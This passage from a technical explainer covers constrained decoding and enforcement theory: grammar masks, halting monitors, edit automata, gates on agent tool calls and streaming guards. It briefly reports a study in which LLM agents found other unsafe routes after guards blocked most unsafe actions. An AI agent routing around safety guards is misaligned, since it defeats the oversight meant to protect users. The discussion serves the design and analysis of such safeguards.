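| "]]" | only if at least two brackets are open |
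| "]," | only if at least two brackets are open |

The simplest engine runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. With an Earley parser, which can handle any context-free grammar, the worst-case time is proportional to the vocabulary size times the cube of the text's length, according to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026).

Most tokens do not need a fresh check at each decoding step. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original XGrammar sorts the vocabulary in advance for each parser state into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on the rest of the stack. During generation, the parser has to check only the last group, which includes tokens such as "]]".

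Park and colleagues justify this sorting with two facts about pushdown automata. First, if an automaton can read a sequence with a certain stack, it can also read it with more markers underneath that stack, so a sequence it can read from an empty stack is always valid. Second, if the automaton can't read a sequence even after all its stack operations are removed, it can't read that sequence with any stack.

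Parser stack classification (PSC) avoids checking tokens individually at run time. Li and colleagues at Peking University prove that the stacks on which a given token is valid form a regular language, so a finite automaton can read the stack and determine whether the token is valid. For "]]", it only has to check for at least two open-bracket markers. PSC combines the automata for all tokens into one, so a single pass over the stack gives the whole mask. If the vocabulary's closing-bracket tokens are "]", "]]" and "]]]", the automaton needs to distinguish only one, two, and three or more open brackets. The infinitely many possible stacks produce only finitely many masks, and PSC computes all the masks in advance.

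PSC works only for deterministic grammars, which cover most programming languages. It also assumes that whenever the parser is ready for more input, some continuation leads to a valid text. Some grammars break this assumption. For example, if every *list* consists of an item, a comma and another *list*, the parser accepts item after item but no list can ever finish. The mask then allows tokens that cannot lead to a valid text. Removing such rules from the grammar beforehand prevents this.

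### Tokens that cross symbol boundaries

Parsers for programming languages usually rely on a lexer, a program that groups characters into symbols such as names, numbers and operators. The grammar describes sequences of these symbols. A model's tokens reflect which character sequences are common in its training text, so they often cross the boundaries between symbols. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model may write the call bar(456) as "ba", "r(4", "5" and "6)". The token "r(4" contains the end of a name, a bracket and the start of a number.

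An engine could forbid tokens that cross a boundary. The model could still write every valid text, but not in its preferred spelling. Koo and colleagues show the effect with two calls that a model can each spell in two ways:

| Text | Tokens | Score | Crosses a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | fo, o(1, 2, 3) | 0.4 | yes |
| bar(456) | bar, (, 456, ) | 0.3 | no |
| foo(123) | foo, (, 123, ) | 0.2 | no |
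| bar(456) | ba, r(4, 5, 6) | 0.1 | yes |

With all four spellings available, foo(123) is clearly the most probable output under the model. If tokens may not cross boundaries, only the two middle rows remain, and bar(456) becomes the most probable.

GreatGramma, the engine by Park and colleagues, handles such tokens with a table that lists the symbol sequences each token could produce from each lexer state. Their worked example has two symbols, B (an "a" followed by one or more "b"s) and C (an "a" followed by one or more "c"s), and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. Suppose the model has written "ab". The tokens "b" and "ac" are both valid, because "b" extends the current B and "ac" completes it and begins a C. The mask blocks the token "ab", which would put a second B after the first. The token "a" could begin either symbol, and the mask allows it because a C is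 still possible.

The lexer can make the mask too strict. Most lexers take the longest possible symbol. In the Java type List&lt;List&lt;T&gt;&gt;, such a lexer reads the two closing brackets as the bit-shift operator "&gt;&gt;", so the parser rejects valid code. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GreatGramma. Li and colleagues reused GreatGramma's lexer for PSC, and they trace all of PSC's errors in their tests to that lexer. Some of these errors arose because some vocabularies split rare characters across several tokens, which the lexer doesn't handle.

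### How fast current engines are

An engine has to compute a new mask for every token, so slow mask computation can slow generation. In tests of XGrammar-2, a model with 8 billion parameters generated 96 tokens per second for a single request, or about one every 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a mask that takes a few microseconds adds almost no delay, but one that takes 300 milliseconds would make generation about 30 times slower.

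The designers of PSC measured the average time per mask for the Llama 3 vocabulary, using a single processor thread:

| Engine | Java | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 26 ms |
| GreatGramma | 21 ms | 8.6 ms |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 ms | 0.073 ms |
| PSC | 0.0024 ms | 0.0023 ms |

PSC's speed depends on preparation, which takes about 28 seconds for a JSON schema, 8 minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. Programming languages seldom change, so one group can do this work and share the result.

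Preparation time matters more when a model calls external tools, because each request may offer a different set of tools and so need a new grammar. XGrammar-2 reports a simulation of 100 requests, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar repeated, but with 500 tools per request, 96% of the grammars' parts did. The system reuses these parts and computes the masks for most states only when the decoder first reaches them. It prepares a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

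Rankings of engines are unreliable, because every group finds its own engine fastest and the tests differ. *GRID* (2026), which presents an engine for SQL, reports a median of 6.6 microseconds per mask for LLGuidance and 3.6 for its own engine. PSC's designers measured an average of 865 microseconds for LLGuidance on SQL with a Qwen vocabulary. *GRID* used a smaller part of SQL, and a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest steps take. In *GRID*'s tests, the slowest tenth of LLGuidance's masks took 384 microseconds or more.

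Measurements of whole systems are more informative for users. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found that a JSON constraint slowed output by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The predicted slowdown was at least twofold. The measured one was smaller because vLLM now computes the masks while the model computes its scores. With XGrammar-2, the gap between constrained and unconstrained generation was at most 6%.

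### Text written out of order

Some models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, and code assistants often fill gaps in an existing file. The text so far is then no longer a prefix. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, replace it with a partial text

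$$x_1 \,\square\, x_2 \,\square \cdots \square\, x_n,$$

where the $x_i$ are fixed pieces and each $\square$ is a gap. The partial text is completable if some strings $y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}$ put $x_1 y_1 x_2 y_2 \cdots y_{n-1} x_n$ in $L$. For example, "int □() { □ 2; }" can become the C++ function "int main() { return 2; }". A prefix $u$ is the special case with one gap, at the end.

The possible fillings form a regular language, whose automaton reads $x_1$, then any characters, then $x_2$, and so on. The partial text is completable exactly when this language and $L$ share a string. If $L$ is context-free, their intersection is too, and a standard test checks whether it is empty. The test marks the grammar symbols that directly produce text, then repeatedly marks any symbol that can produce text through marked ones. The intersection contains a string if the start symbol gets marked. The grammar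 for the intersection can be very large, so Mündler and colleagues construct only the parts that the search reaches.

Their decoder runs the test on each token the model proposes for a given place, instead of computing a full mask. It inserts the token if it passes and requests another if it fails. After 100 rejections, it inserts a valid filling that the search has found. On models with 7 billion parameters, generation took less than twice as long on average.

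A diffusion model fills one blank with each accepted token, so generation always ends. However, the number of blanks is fixed and the test allows fillings of any length, so the test is slightly too loose. For example, a program that needs three more tokens but has only two blanks left passes the test, even though the model has no room to complete it.

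## What monitors, masks and buffers can enforce

The exact mask for digit arrays permits the endless output [1,1,1,… because every prefix of it can still become a valid array. A theory from computer security shows that no mask can guarantee an ending without blocking some valid arrays. The theory compares the powers of mechanisms that monitor a running program and intervene before a forbidden step. Some can only stop the program, some can make it take a different step, and some can hold steps back until later ones have arrived.

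### Monitors that can only halt a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied the weakest of these mechanisms, a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way.

Such a monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce a policy only if each run satisfies or violates the policy regardless of other runs. This excludes most secrecy rules, since whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. If a prefix violates the policy, every continuation must violate it too. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't allow an invalid prefix on the chance that later steps will repair it. Every invalid run must also become invalid after finitely many steps, or the monitor would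 never intervene. Schneider shows that a policy meeting all these conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

For example, once an online shopper has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering. But it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing, and however long the delivery takes, it may still come.

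Adding a deadline turns such a policy into a safety property, as it did for the pedestrian light. For example, "no user waits forever for the printer" becomes "no user waits more than 100 steps." A monitor can enforce the deadline by terminating the program before step 101, although the user still doesn't get the printer. Schneider notes that enforcing a strict policy also enforces every weaker one, but forbids runs that the weaker policy allows. A monitor that forbids every run, for instance, enforces every policy.

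### Soundness and transparency

A useful mechanism must therefore do more than prevent violations. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes two requirements. A mechanism is *sound* if it prevents every run that violates the policy, and *transparent* if it never interferes with a run that complies.

*ChopChop* uses "sound" in much the same sense for decoders. Its "completeness" is close to transparency but requires only that every valid output stay possible, whereas transparency requires a valid run to come through unchanged.

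To apply this to a decoder that chooses tokens at random, suppose the sampler draws each token from the model's original probabilities and draws again whenever the mask forbids the result. If $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens, a permitted token $v$ comes out with probability

$$p(v)\,\bigl(1 + (1-Z) + (1-Z)^2 + \cdots\bigr) = \frac{p(v)}{Z},$$

which is its probability under ordinary masking. In this version, the mask interferes only when it forces a new draw. If the model's first draws spell out a member of $L$ and then the end token, an exact mask never forces one. Exact masking is therefore transparent, and it is sound for the requirement "ends only when in $L$".

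### Interventions and control

A halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example "the program performs a certain action before it terminates". If termination counts as an event, this is a safety property, because terminating too early is a violation that nothing can repair. But a monitor that can only terminate the program would commit that violation by intervening. They conclude that a mechanism enforces a policy only if the program and the mechanism together comply with it.

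A monitor that can only cut the text off can't enforce the rule "does not end before a citation has appeared", but a mask can, by blocking the end token until a citation appears.

An intervention also has to come early enough. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. A monitor that catches the first program using the resource after its announcement is too late, because the second program may already have it. To prevent the conflict, the monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the first program might use the resource again, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. A decoder that lets the model write "[," and only then withholds the end token also intervenes too late.

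Basin and colleagues distinguish steps that a mechanism can prevent from steps that it can only observe. Their standard example of the latter is the tick of a clock. Consider two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Every request must receive a delivery within three time units.

A policy that requires a minimum wait before a login and a policy that requires an action before a deadline are both safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the second, because the violation happens at a clock tick, and stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Basin and colleagues therefore narrow the definition of safety to require that every violation is already irreparable at a prefix ending in a step the monitor can prevent. They prove that deciding whether a policy is enforceable in this sense is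 PSPACE-complete for regular languages and undecidable in general for context-free ones.

A mask controls every token the model writes, including the end token. It doesn't control the clock, the user's messages or the text that external tools return. It can therefore enforce "at most 200 tokens" but not "within two seconds". It can stop the model from writing a 16-digit number, but it can't keep such numbers out of the whole conversation if a database lookup may return one.

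### How a mask differs from a halting monitor

Suppose a model has written "[1," and the most probable next token is another comma. A halting monitor would end the run there, leaving a broken array. A mask rules out the comma, so the model continues with a digit. The mask acts before the model emits a token, so the decoder has nothing to undo. A mask can also force a particular token by permitting only that one.

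Unlike a halting monitor, a mask can't simply stop. The sampler has to choose a token at every step, and the end token is available only if the text is complete. Schneider considers monitors that respond to a forbidden step by letting the program try another, and finds that fewer policies would be enforceable if this were the only permitted response. Some safety properties have compliant prefixes that no further step can extend without a violation.

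Such a prefix is a dead end for a decoder. For example, a rule might limit an output to three tokens and forbid it from ending until it is a complete digit array. The prefix "[1," breaks neither condition, but the output can't end there because the array is incomplete, and the length limit forbids a fourth token. An exact mask avoids this by blocking the comma after "[1".

### The runs a mask permits always form a safety property

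A mask is a function $M$ that assigns to each prefix $u$ the set $M(u)$ of tokens permitted next. As in the padded encoding, let a run be an infinite sequence $x_1 x_2 x_3 \ldots$ in which a finished text continues with end tokens forever. The mask permits the run if

$$x_n \in M(x_1 \ldots x_{n-1})$$

at every step $n$ up to and including the first end token, if there is one.

Any run that the mask does not permit has a first forbidden step, say step $n$. Every run that begins with $x_1 \ldots x_n$ contains the same forbidden step, so the mask permits none of these runs, and $x_1 \ldots x_n$ is a bad prefix. Since every forbidden run has a bad prefix, the permitted runs form a safety property.

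The proof does not depend on how an engine computes $M$. The result would still hold if a second language model or a person chose the permitted tokens. If the mask depends on random numbers, the argument applies separately to each possible sequence of them.

Even a more sophisticated mask for digit arrays cannot prevent the endless run without blocking some valid array, because any safety property that includes every valid array also includes that run.

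### A guaranteed ending needs a maximum length

A mask can still guarantee that generation ends if it is allowed to block valid outputs. If the mask permits no endless run, generation stops whichever allowed tokens the model generates, and there is a fixed number $N$ such that every output has at most $N$ tokens.

In the proof, the prefixes that the model can reach under the mask form a tree. The root is the empty prefix, and the children of each prefix are its permitted one-token extensions. Each prefix has finitely many children because the vocabulary is finite.

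If the outputs had no maximum length, the tree would contain infinitely many prefixes. The root has finitely many branches, so at least one branch would contain infinitely many prefixes. The first prefix on that branch also has finitely many branches, so at least one of those would again contain infinitely many prefixes. Repeating this choice forever would produce an endless sequence of permitted tokens, which contradicts the assumption. The tree is therefore finite, and $N$ is the length of its longest prefix.

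The step from an infinite tree to an endless path is König's lemma, and it depends on the vocabulary being finite. If every whole number were a single token, a mask could let the model begin with any number $n$ and then permit exactly $n$ more tokens. Every output would end, but there would be no maximum length. A real model has to write $n$ in digits, so the mask would also have to guarantee that the digits stop.

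The lemma applies equally to other events. If a mask guarantees that a closing bracket will appear whatever the model chooses, there is a fixed step by which it must have appeared. A mask can therefore secure a liveness property only by enforcing a stricter safety property with a deadline. (The lemma concerns what is possible, so it does not exclude a mask under which endless runs are possible but have probability zero.)

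Whether a deadline must exclude valid outputs depends on whether $L$ has a longest member. If it does, as when the answer must be a date in a fixed format or one of five category names, the exact mask already guarantees an ending without excluding any valid output, because no completable prefix is longer than that member. If $L$ has no longest member, every deadline excludes valid outputs. In the toy vocabulary, an array of $k$ digits takes $2k+1$ tokens, so a maximum of 101 tokens rules out every array with more than 50 digits.

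Hamlen and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for tools that inspect a program before it runs. No such tool can decide for every program whether it eventually terminates. A tool could be designed to accept only programs that terminate within 100 steps, but it would then reject every program that terminates later.

### Actions that cannot be taken back

A token can't be removed from the text once a mask has let it through, and some actions outside the text can't be undone either. Language models increasingly work as agents, which call external tools to send email, edit files or move money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes gates that can allow, block or replace each call an agent proposes before it takes effect. A gate might enforce a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or block all messages once the user has withdrawn permission.

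Ray's first theorem is that a gate can enforce a policy both soundly and transparently exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize the policy's good prefixes. A prefix is good if it does not contain a bad prefix. The theorem covers gates built as automata with memory for data and counters. For the transfer limit, such a gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. A remark extends the result to gates that run any algorithm that can decide whether a prefix is good.

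One direction of the proof is simple, because the gate can follow the run with its automaton and block any call that would create a bad prefix. For the other direction, suppose that the policy is not a safety property. Then some run violates it even though every prefix of that run can be extended to a compliant run. When the agent proposes the first call of the violating run, that call could also begin a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The same holds for every later call, so the gate allows the entire violating run. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices does no better. A transparent mask allows the endless array [1,1,1,… for the same reason.

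The theorem assumes the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "Does this email contain personal data?" Ray deals with fallible judges separately.

Even letting a gate replace calls does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce. Ray illustrates the limit with the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A transparent gate has to allow a payment, because a payment followed by a confirmation complies with the rule. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already been sent. Replacing the payment with a different action would violate transparency, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would leave the same problem.

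Edit automata, a more powerful mechanism introduced by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, can enforce this rule because they can suppress an action and insert it later. As Ray explains, an edit automaton holds the payment back until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment. Either way, the actions that take effect comply with the rule.

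This works only if the payment can be delayed. If the agent confirms a purchase only after seeing a receipt for the payment, holding the payment until the agent confirms means that neither ever happens. Ray points out more generally that edit automata require actions that a mechanism can delay and reissue.

Unlike a mask, Ray's gate can block every further call and still comply with the policy, because a blocked call has no external effect. However, an agent that does nothing does not complete its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which guards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

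### Holding back the whole output

A serving system can apply the edit automaton's method to an entire answer by withholding the text until it is complete. The system then runs a checker on the finished text and releases it only if it passes. Otherwise, it discards the text and tries again.

A buffer releases the complete text to the reader in a single event, so the system can check the text first. "Every released text is in $L$" is therefore an enforceable safety property for any $L$ whose membership a program can decide. This includes pure liveness requirements, such as "contains a citation" and "the last token is a full stop", and rules that would be awkward to turn into a mask, such as "the number of words is prime".

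The price is repeated work. If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, the first success comes at attempt $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, and the average number of attempts is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

In tests by Koo and colleagues without a mask, 65% of the larger Gemma model's answers and 9% of the smaller model's followed the required format. The table uses these two rates and adds 1% for comparison.

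| Chance that an attempt passes | Average attempts | Chance that five attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 9% | 11 | 62% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% |

These figures assume that every question has the same pass rate. If some questions are much harder than others, the average number of attempts is higher, because most of them go to the hard questions. The figures also assume random sampling, since with greedy decoding a second attempt at the same prompt produces the same text and fails again.

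Retrying preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which masking can distort. In Alpay and Senturk's example with the outputs "a" and "ba", retries keep the share of "ba" at about 6%, whereas masking raises it to 40%. But only 6.4% of attempts are valid, so each released output takes about 16 attempts on average.

Holding the text back doesn't guarantee that the reader will receive anything. An attempt that never ends never reaches the checker, so the system has to cut off long attempts and count them as failures. If the model can't produce a valid text, $p$ is zero and the retries continue forever. Limiting the number of attempts prevents this, but the system must then report failure to the program that requested the answer, and that program has to handle it.

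The reader also loses streaming, the display of text as the model writes it. At 96 tokens per second, the speed in one XGrammar-2 test, the reader waits about five seconds for a 500-token answer. If attempts run one after another and each takes that long, the average wait grows to eight seconds at a pass rate of 65% and to almost a minute at 9%. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

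A developer can combine the two methods by masking for syntax and then checking the finished text for everything else. The checker then doesn't have to reject texts for errors that the mask prevents.

The retry method fails once an attempt has effects outside the text. If an agent sends a payment halfway through an attempt, discarding the text does not return the money.

### Checking text while it streams

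A system can also release text in pieces and check each piece first. If the output is a series of JSON records, for instance, the system can hold back each record until it is complete and valid. A reader who stops the stream at any time then has only whole records. The reader has to wait for each record to be finished, but not for the entire output.

In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) studies a guard that checks streamed text, arriving in chunks of arbitrary size, for forbidden combinations of patterns. Each rule consists of two regular expressions, and the guard blocks the stream once both have matched somewhere in the text. It decides before releasing each chunk, so it withholds the one that would complete the combination.

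Chunks can divide a pattern at any point, and a match at the end of the text so far may be temporary. Frost illustrates this with a rule that forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" from appearing in the same text:

| Chunk | Is "color" present? | Is "shape" present? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | for now | no | release |
| "s " | no | no | release |
| "color " | yes | no | release |
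| "shape" | yes | for now | withhold |

The first match disappears when the next chunk turns "color" into "colors". The third chunk ends with a space, which makes the match for "color" permanent. The guard then withholds "shape", although the next chunk might have turned it into "shapes".

The guard's decision can therefore depend on how the text is divided. If "shapes" had arrived as a single chunk, the guard would have released it. As the example of "hell" and "hello" showed, a ban on a whole word is not a safety property over finite strings. The guard turns it into one by treating a temporary match as final. Holding each chunk back until the next character arrives would avoid the false alarm but add a short delay.

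Frost's guard keeps the current states of its automata from one chunk to the next, so it doesn't need to rescan earlier text. Rescanning the whole text after every chunk would take work that grows with the square of the text's length, and rescanning only the last few hundred characters would miss a pattern whose beginning and end are further apart than that. Frost proves that the guard makes the same decision as full rescanning at every chunk boundary, however the text is divided. The two methods agreed in all of about 200,000 test cases.

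With 64-character chunks, the guard took 30 milliseconds to process a 16,384-character text, while rescanning took 97. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because it runs less often when chunks are larger and uses the programming language's highly optimized built-in search.

In enforcement theory, this guard is a halting monitor. When it blocks something, it ends the stream, and the reader keeps the text already released. It can keep a forbidden combination out of that text, but it can't ensure that the text ends with a closing bracket or contains a citation. It also catches only the wording in its patterns, so it misses paraphrases.

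Other streaming guards use trained classifiers to check meaning as well as wording. SentGuard, which Frost describes, holds back about a sentence at a time and releases it once a classifier approves it. The reader waits for a sentence at most, but the classifier can make mistakes and must judge each sentence before the model has written the rest of the answer.

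## Outputs that get stuck or never end

An exact mask ensures that every prefix can be completed and that at least one token is always allowed, but the decoder can still fail to produce a finished text. Most decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can remove every token the mask permits. Even if some permitted tokens remain at every step, the sampler may keep choosing ones that extend the text and never ones that end it.

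### How a filter creates a dead end

If a decoder applies a top-$k$ filter before the mask, the mask may reject every token the filter keeps. This can happen because the filter depends on the model's probabilities, while the mask depends on the rule.

Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, calculated how often GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reaches a dead end. Their prompt asked for an example of a real number from 0 up to but not including 1. The mask allowed only "0." followed by digits, and the filter kept the 200 most probable tokens. The decoder wrote a valid number with probability about 0.566 and reached a dead end with probability about 0.434.

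All ten digits passed the filter after "0.", so the sampler could pick any of them. If it picked 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, only the end token was left, and the output ended. If it picked 0, 6, 7, 8 or 9, neither the end token nor any digit was among the 200 most probable tokens. For example, the mask permits the end token after "0.7" because that is already a valid number, but the filter had removed it.

The filter also reduced the possible outputs from the infinitely many decimals that the mask alone permits to only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

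Reversing the order prevents dead ends. If the decoder applies the mask first and then keeps the $k$ most probable *permitted* tokens, at least one token always remains. But the sampler may then have to choose a token that the model ranks thousands of places down, the kind the filter was meant to exclude.

### Backtracking

Iturbide and colleagues keep the original order and let the decoder delete tokens. Their procedure maintains a list of blocked tokens for each prefix, which is empty at the start:

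1. Begin with the empty text.
2. Find the tokens that pass the filter and the mask and are not on the block list for the current text. If there are any, draw one according to their probabilities. If it is the end token, return the text. Otherwise append it and repeat this step.
3. If there are none, delete the last token of the text, add it to the block list for the prefix that remains, and go back to step 2. If the text is already empty, report failure.

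When GPT-2 gets stuck at "0.7", the procedure deletes the 7, blocks it after "0." and draws again from the other nine digits. If it blocked all ten digits, "0." would become a dead end too, and the procedure would delete the decimal point. The block list carries over from one output to the next, so the decoder visits each dead end only once. In the GPT-2 example, the procedure has blocked all the dead ends after five visits.

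Iturbide and colleagues prove that blocking these tokens leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged. A blocked token leads only to dead ends, so no finished output contains it at that point, and the procedure never blocks the end token. The procedure can't restore outputs that the filter excludes, so "0.7" remains impossible.

Backtracking changes the probabilities of the finished outputs. Suppose a model begins with "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5. After "a" it always ends. After "b" it ends with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes "x", which is a dead end. Without backtracking, the decoder finishes "a" with probability 0.5 and "b" with probability 0.05, so "a" makes up 91% of the finished outputs. With backtracking, a decoder stuck at "bx" returns to "b" and ends there, so "a" and "b" each make up half. Starting again from the beginning would keep the share of "a" at 91%.

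Like any method that discards text, backtracking works only if nobody has yet read or acted on the deleted tokens.

*IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) uses backtracking to fix errors that a grammar can't detect, such as a database query that names a nonexistent column. A developer writes a short program with three commands. "Forward" generates text up to the end of a chosen grammar symbol, such as a column name. "View" returns the symbols of that type written so far, and "backward" deletes the latest one. The program can therefore check each column name as soon as it is complete and, if the column doesn't exist, have the model rewrite only that name.

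IterGen multiplies the probabilities of rejected tokens by $(1-\gamma)^{\alpha}$ instead of blocking them, where $\alpha$ is the number of times the decoder has backtracked over the token and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty. The database tests used $\gamma = 0.7$, so the factor is 0.3 after one rejection and 0.09 after two. Those tests used greedy decoding, which would produce the same wrong name every time without a penalty.

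Completely blocking the first token of a rejected name would be risky because a correct name can start with the same token. If "customer_age" doesn't exist but "customer_name" does, blocking "customer" would rule out both. The penalty still makes the correct name less likely, and Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that it can skew the distribution at the first token of a new attempt.

Across nine models, an average of 76% of IterGen's queries ran without an error, compared with 64% for a grammar mask alone and 50% for unconstrained generation. The program stops after a set number of attempts (20 in these tests), so it can still return an unfinished query or one with a wrong name.

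Both methods backtrack only when no token is left or a check fails. Neither happens in an array that simply keeps growing.

### The probability of ending

Let $h_k$ be the probability that an output ends at its $k$-th opportunity, given that it has not ended before. The output is still unfinished after $n$ opportunities with probability $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$, and therefore

$$P(\text{ends}) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - h_k).$$

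An array of digits can close after any digit, because the mask permits both "]" and a comma there. If the sampler picks "]" with probability 1/2 each time, the array is still open after $n$ digits with probability $(1/2)^n$. This tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the array closes with probability one, even though the mask permits an endless array.

Now suppose that closing becomes less likely as the array grows, with probability $1/(k+1)^2$ after the $k$-th digit. The first few values are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Each factor in the product is then

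$$1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2} = \frac{k(k+2)}{(k+1)^2},$$

and most of the numerators and denominators cancel:

$$\frac{1\cdot 3}{2\cdot 2}\cdot\frac{2\cdot 4}{3\cdot 3}\cdot\frac{3\cdot 5}{4\cdot 4}\cdots\frac{n(n+2)}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{2}.$$

Half of these arrays never close, even though "]" has a positive probability after every digit. The table adds an intermediate case.

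| Chance of "]" after digit $k$ | Open after 10 digits | Open after 1,000 digits | Never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2$ | 0.1% | practically 0% | 0% |
| $1/(k+1)$ | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| $1/(k+1)^2$ | 54.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

The intermediate arrays close with probability one, but their average length is infinite because the average number of digits is the sum of the probabilities that the array is still open at each step, which here is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$. An output that ends with probability one can therefore be too long to use.

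Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the general condition. If no $h_k$ equals 1, the output ends with probability one exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} h_k = \infty.$$

One direction follows from the inequality $1-x \leq e^{-x}$, which makes the product at most $e^{-(h_1+h_2+\cdots)}$. The sums for the first two rows of the table are infinite, while $1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \cdots$ is only about 0.645.

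In a real model, the chance of ending depends on the text as well as its length. Du and colleagues define $h_k$ as the average chance of ending over all unfinished texts of a given length, weighted by their probabilities. This average is hard to compute, so they also offer a simpler test. The output ends with probability one if the end token's probability at each step $t$ is at least $f(t)$ for every possible text so far, and the sum of $f(t)$ over all steps is infinite.

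In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) show that if a network's internal values stay within fixed bounds, the end token's probability never falls below some constant $\xi > 0$. The chance that the output is unfinished after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which tends to zero. Du and colleagues extend this result to Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, by proving that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers has such a constant. Without a filter or a mask, the output of such a Transformer therefore ends with probability one.

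A filter can break this guarantee. Welleck and colleagues construct a model that always ranks the end token last. Its output ends with probability one under plain sampling, but any filter that discards the least probable token makes it run forever. They also found that when a version of GPT-2 continued Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, 38% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. They propose keeping the end token among the candidates at every step, so that its probability never drops below the one the model gives it.

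### How a mask changes the chance of ending

A constrained decoder cannot use that remedy, because it must block the end token whenever the text is incomplete. For regular languages, however, plain sampling with an exact mask still ends with probability one. A Transformer gives every token at least some positive constant probability $\xi$, and masking can only raise the probabilities of permitted tokens. If the automaton can always reach an accepting state within $m$ tokens, then from any point the decoder completes the text and ends within $m+1$ steps with probability at least $\xi^{m+1}$. This bound applies again each time the decoder fails to end within $m+1$ steps, so the probability that it never ends is zero.

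The argument fails for nested structures because the number of tokens needed to close them grows with their depth. One example is the set of texts such as "(()())", in which the first parenthesis closes only at the end. At every step, a model might give probability 0.6 to "(", 0.3 to ")" and 0.1 to the end token. Without a mask, its output ends with probability one, after nine tokens on average. While a parenthesis is open, the mask blocks the end token, which raises the probability of "(" to 2/3 and that of ")" to 1/3.

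Let $x$ be the probability that an open parenthesis ever closes. Either the next token closes it, or the next token opens another one, and then both have to close:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}x^2.$$

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The smaller one is correct, because parentheses open twice as often as they close, so the depth tends to grow. The mask therefore lowers the probability of ending from 1 to 1/2.

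A mask can also make an output more likely to end. For example, if the mask allows only a date in a fixed format, the model has to stop after the date, even if it would otherwise go on to explain it.

In a digit array, the effect of masking on length depends on the ratio between the model's probabilities for "]" and the comma, even when both tokens are unlikely. If the model assigns 0.02 to each and the rest to text that the rule forbids, masking raises the chance of closing from 2% to 50%. If it assigns 0.02 to the comma but only 0.0002 to the bracket, the decoder picks the comma 99% of the time.

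As Alpay and Senturk point out, sampling from the model's own distribution over valid outputs requires a further correction. The decoder has to weight each token by the probability that the model would go on to complete the text. If $F(u)$ is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from $u$, ends with a valid text, the corrected probability of token $v$ is

$$\frac{p(v)\,F(uv)}{\sum_{w} p(w)\,F(uw)}.$$

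In the example with parentheses, the unmasked model has probability $y$ of closing an open parenthesis before it writes the end token, where $y = 0.3 + 0.6y^2$, so $y \approx 0.392$. Each additional open parenthesis multiplies $F$ by $y$, so the corrected probability of ")" is $0.3/y \approx 0.76$ at every depth, compared with 0.33 under ordinary masking. With the correction, every parenthesis closes with probability one.

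Computing $F$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, discuss a method that estimates $F$ from earlier samples. They consider it workable for simple grammars but not for their own task, where the set of valid programs is very large. Retrying until an output is valid does not require $F$.

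### Why loops persist

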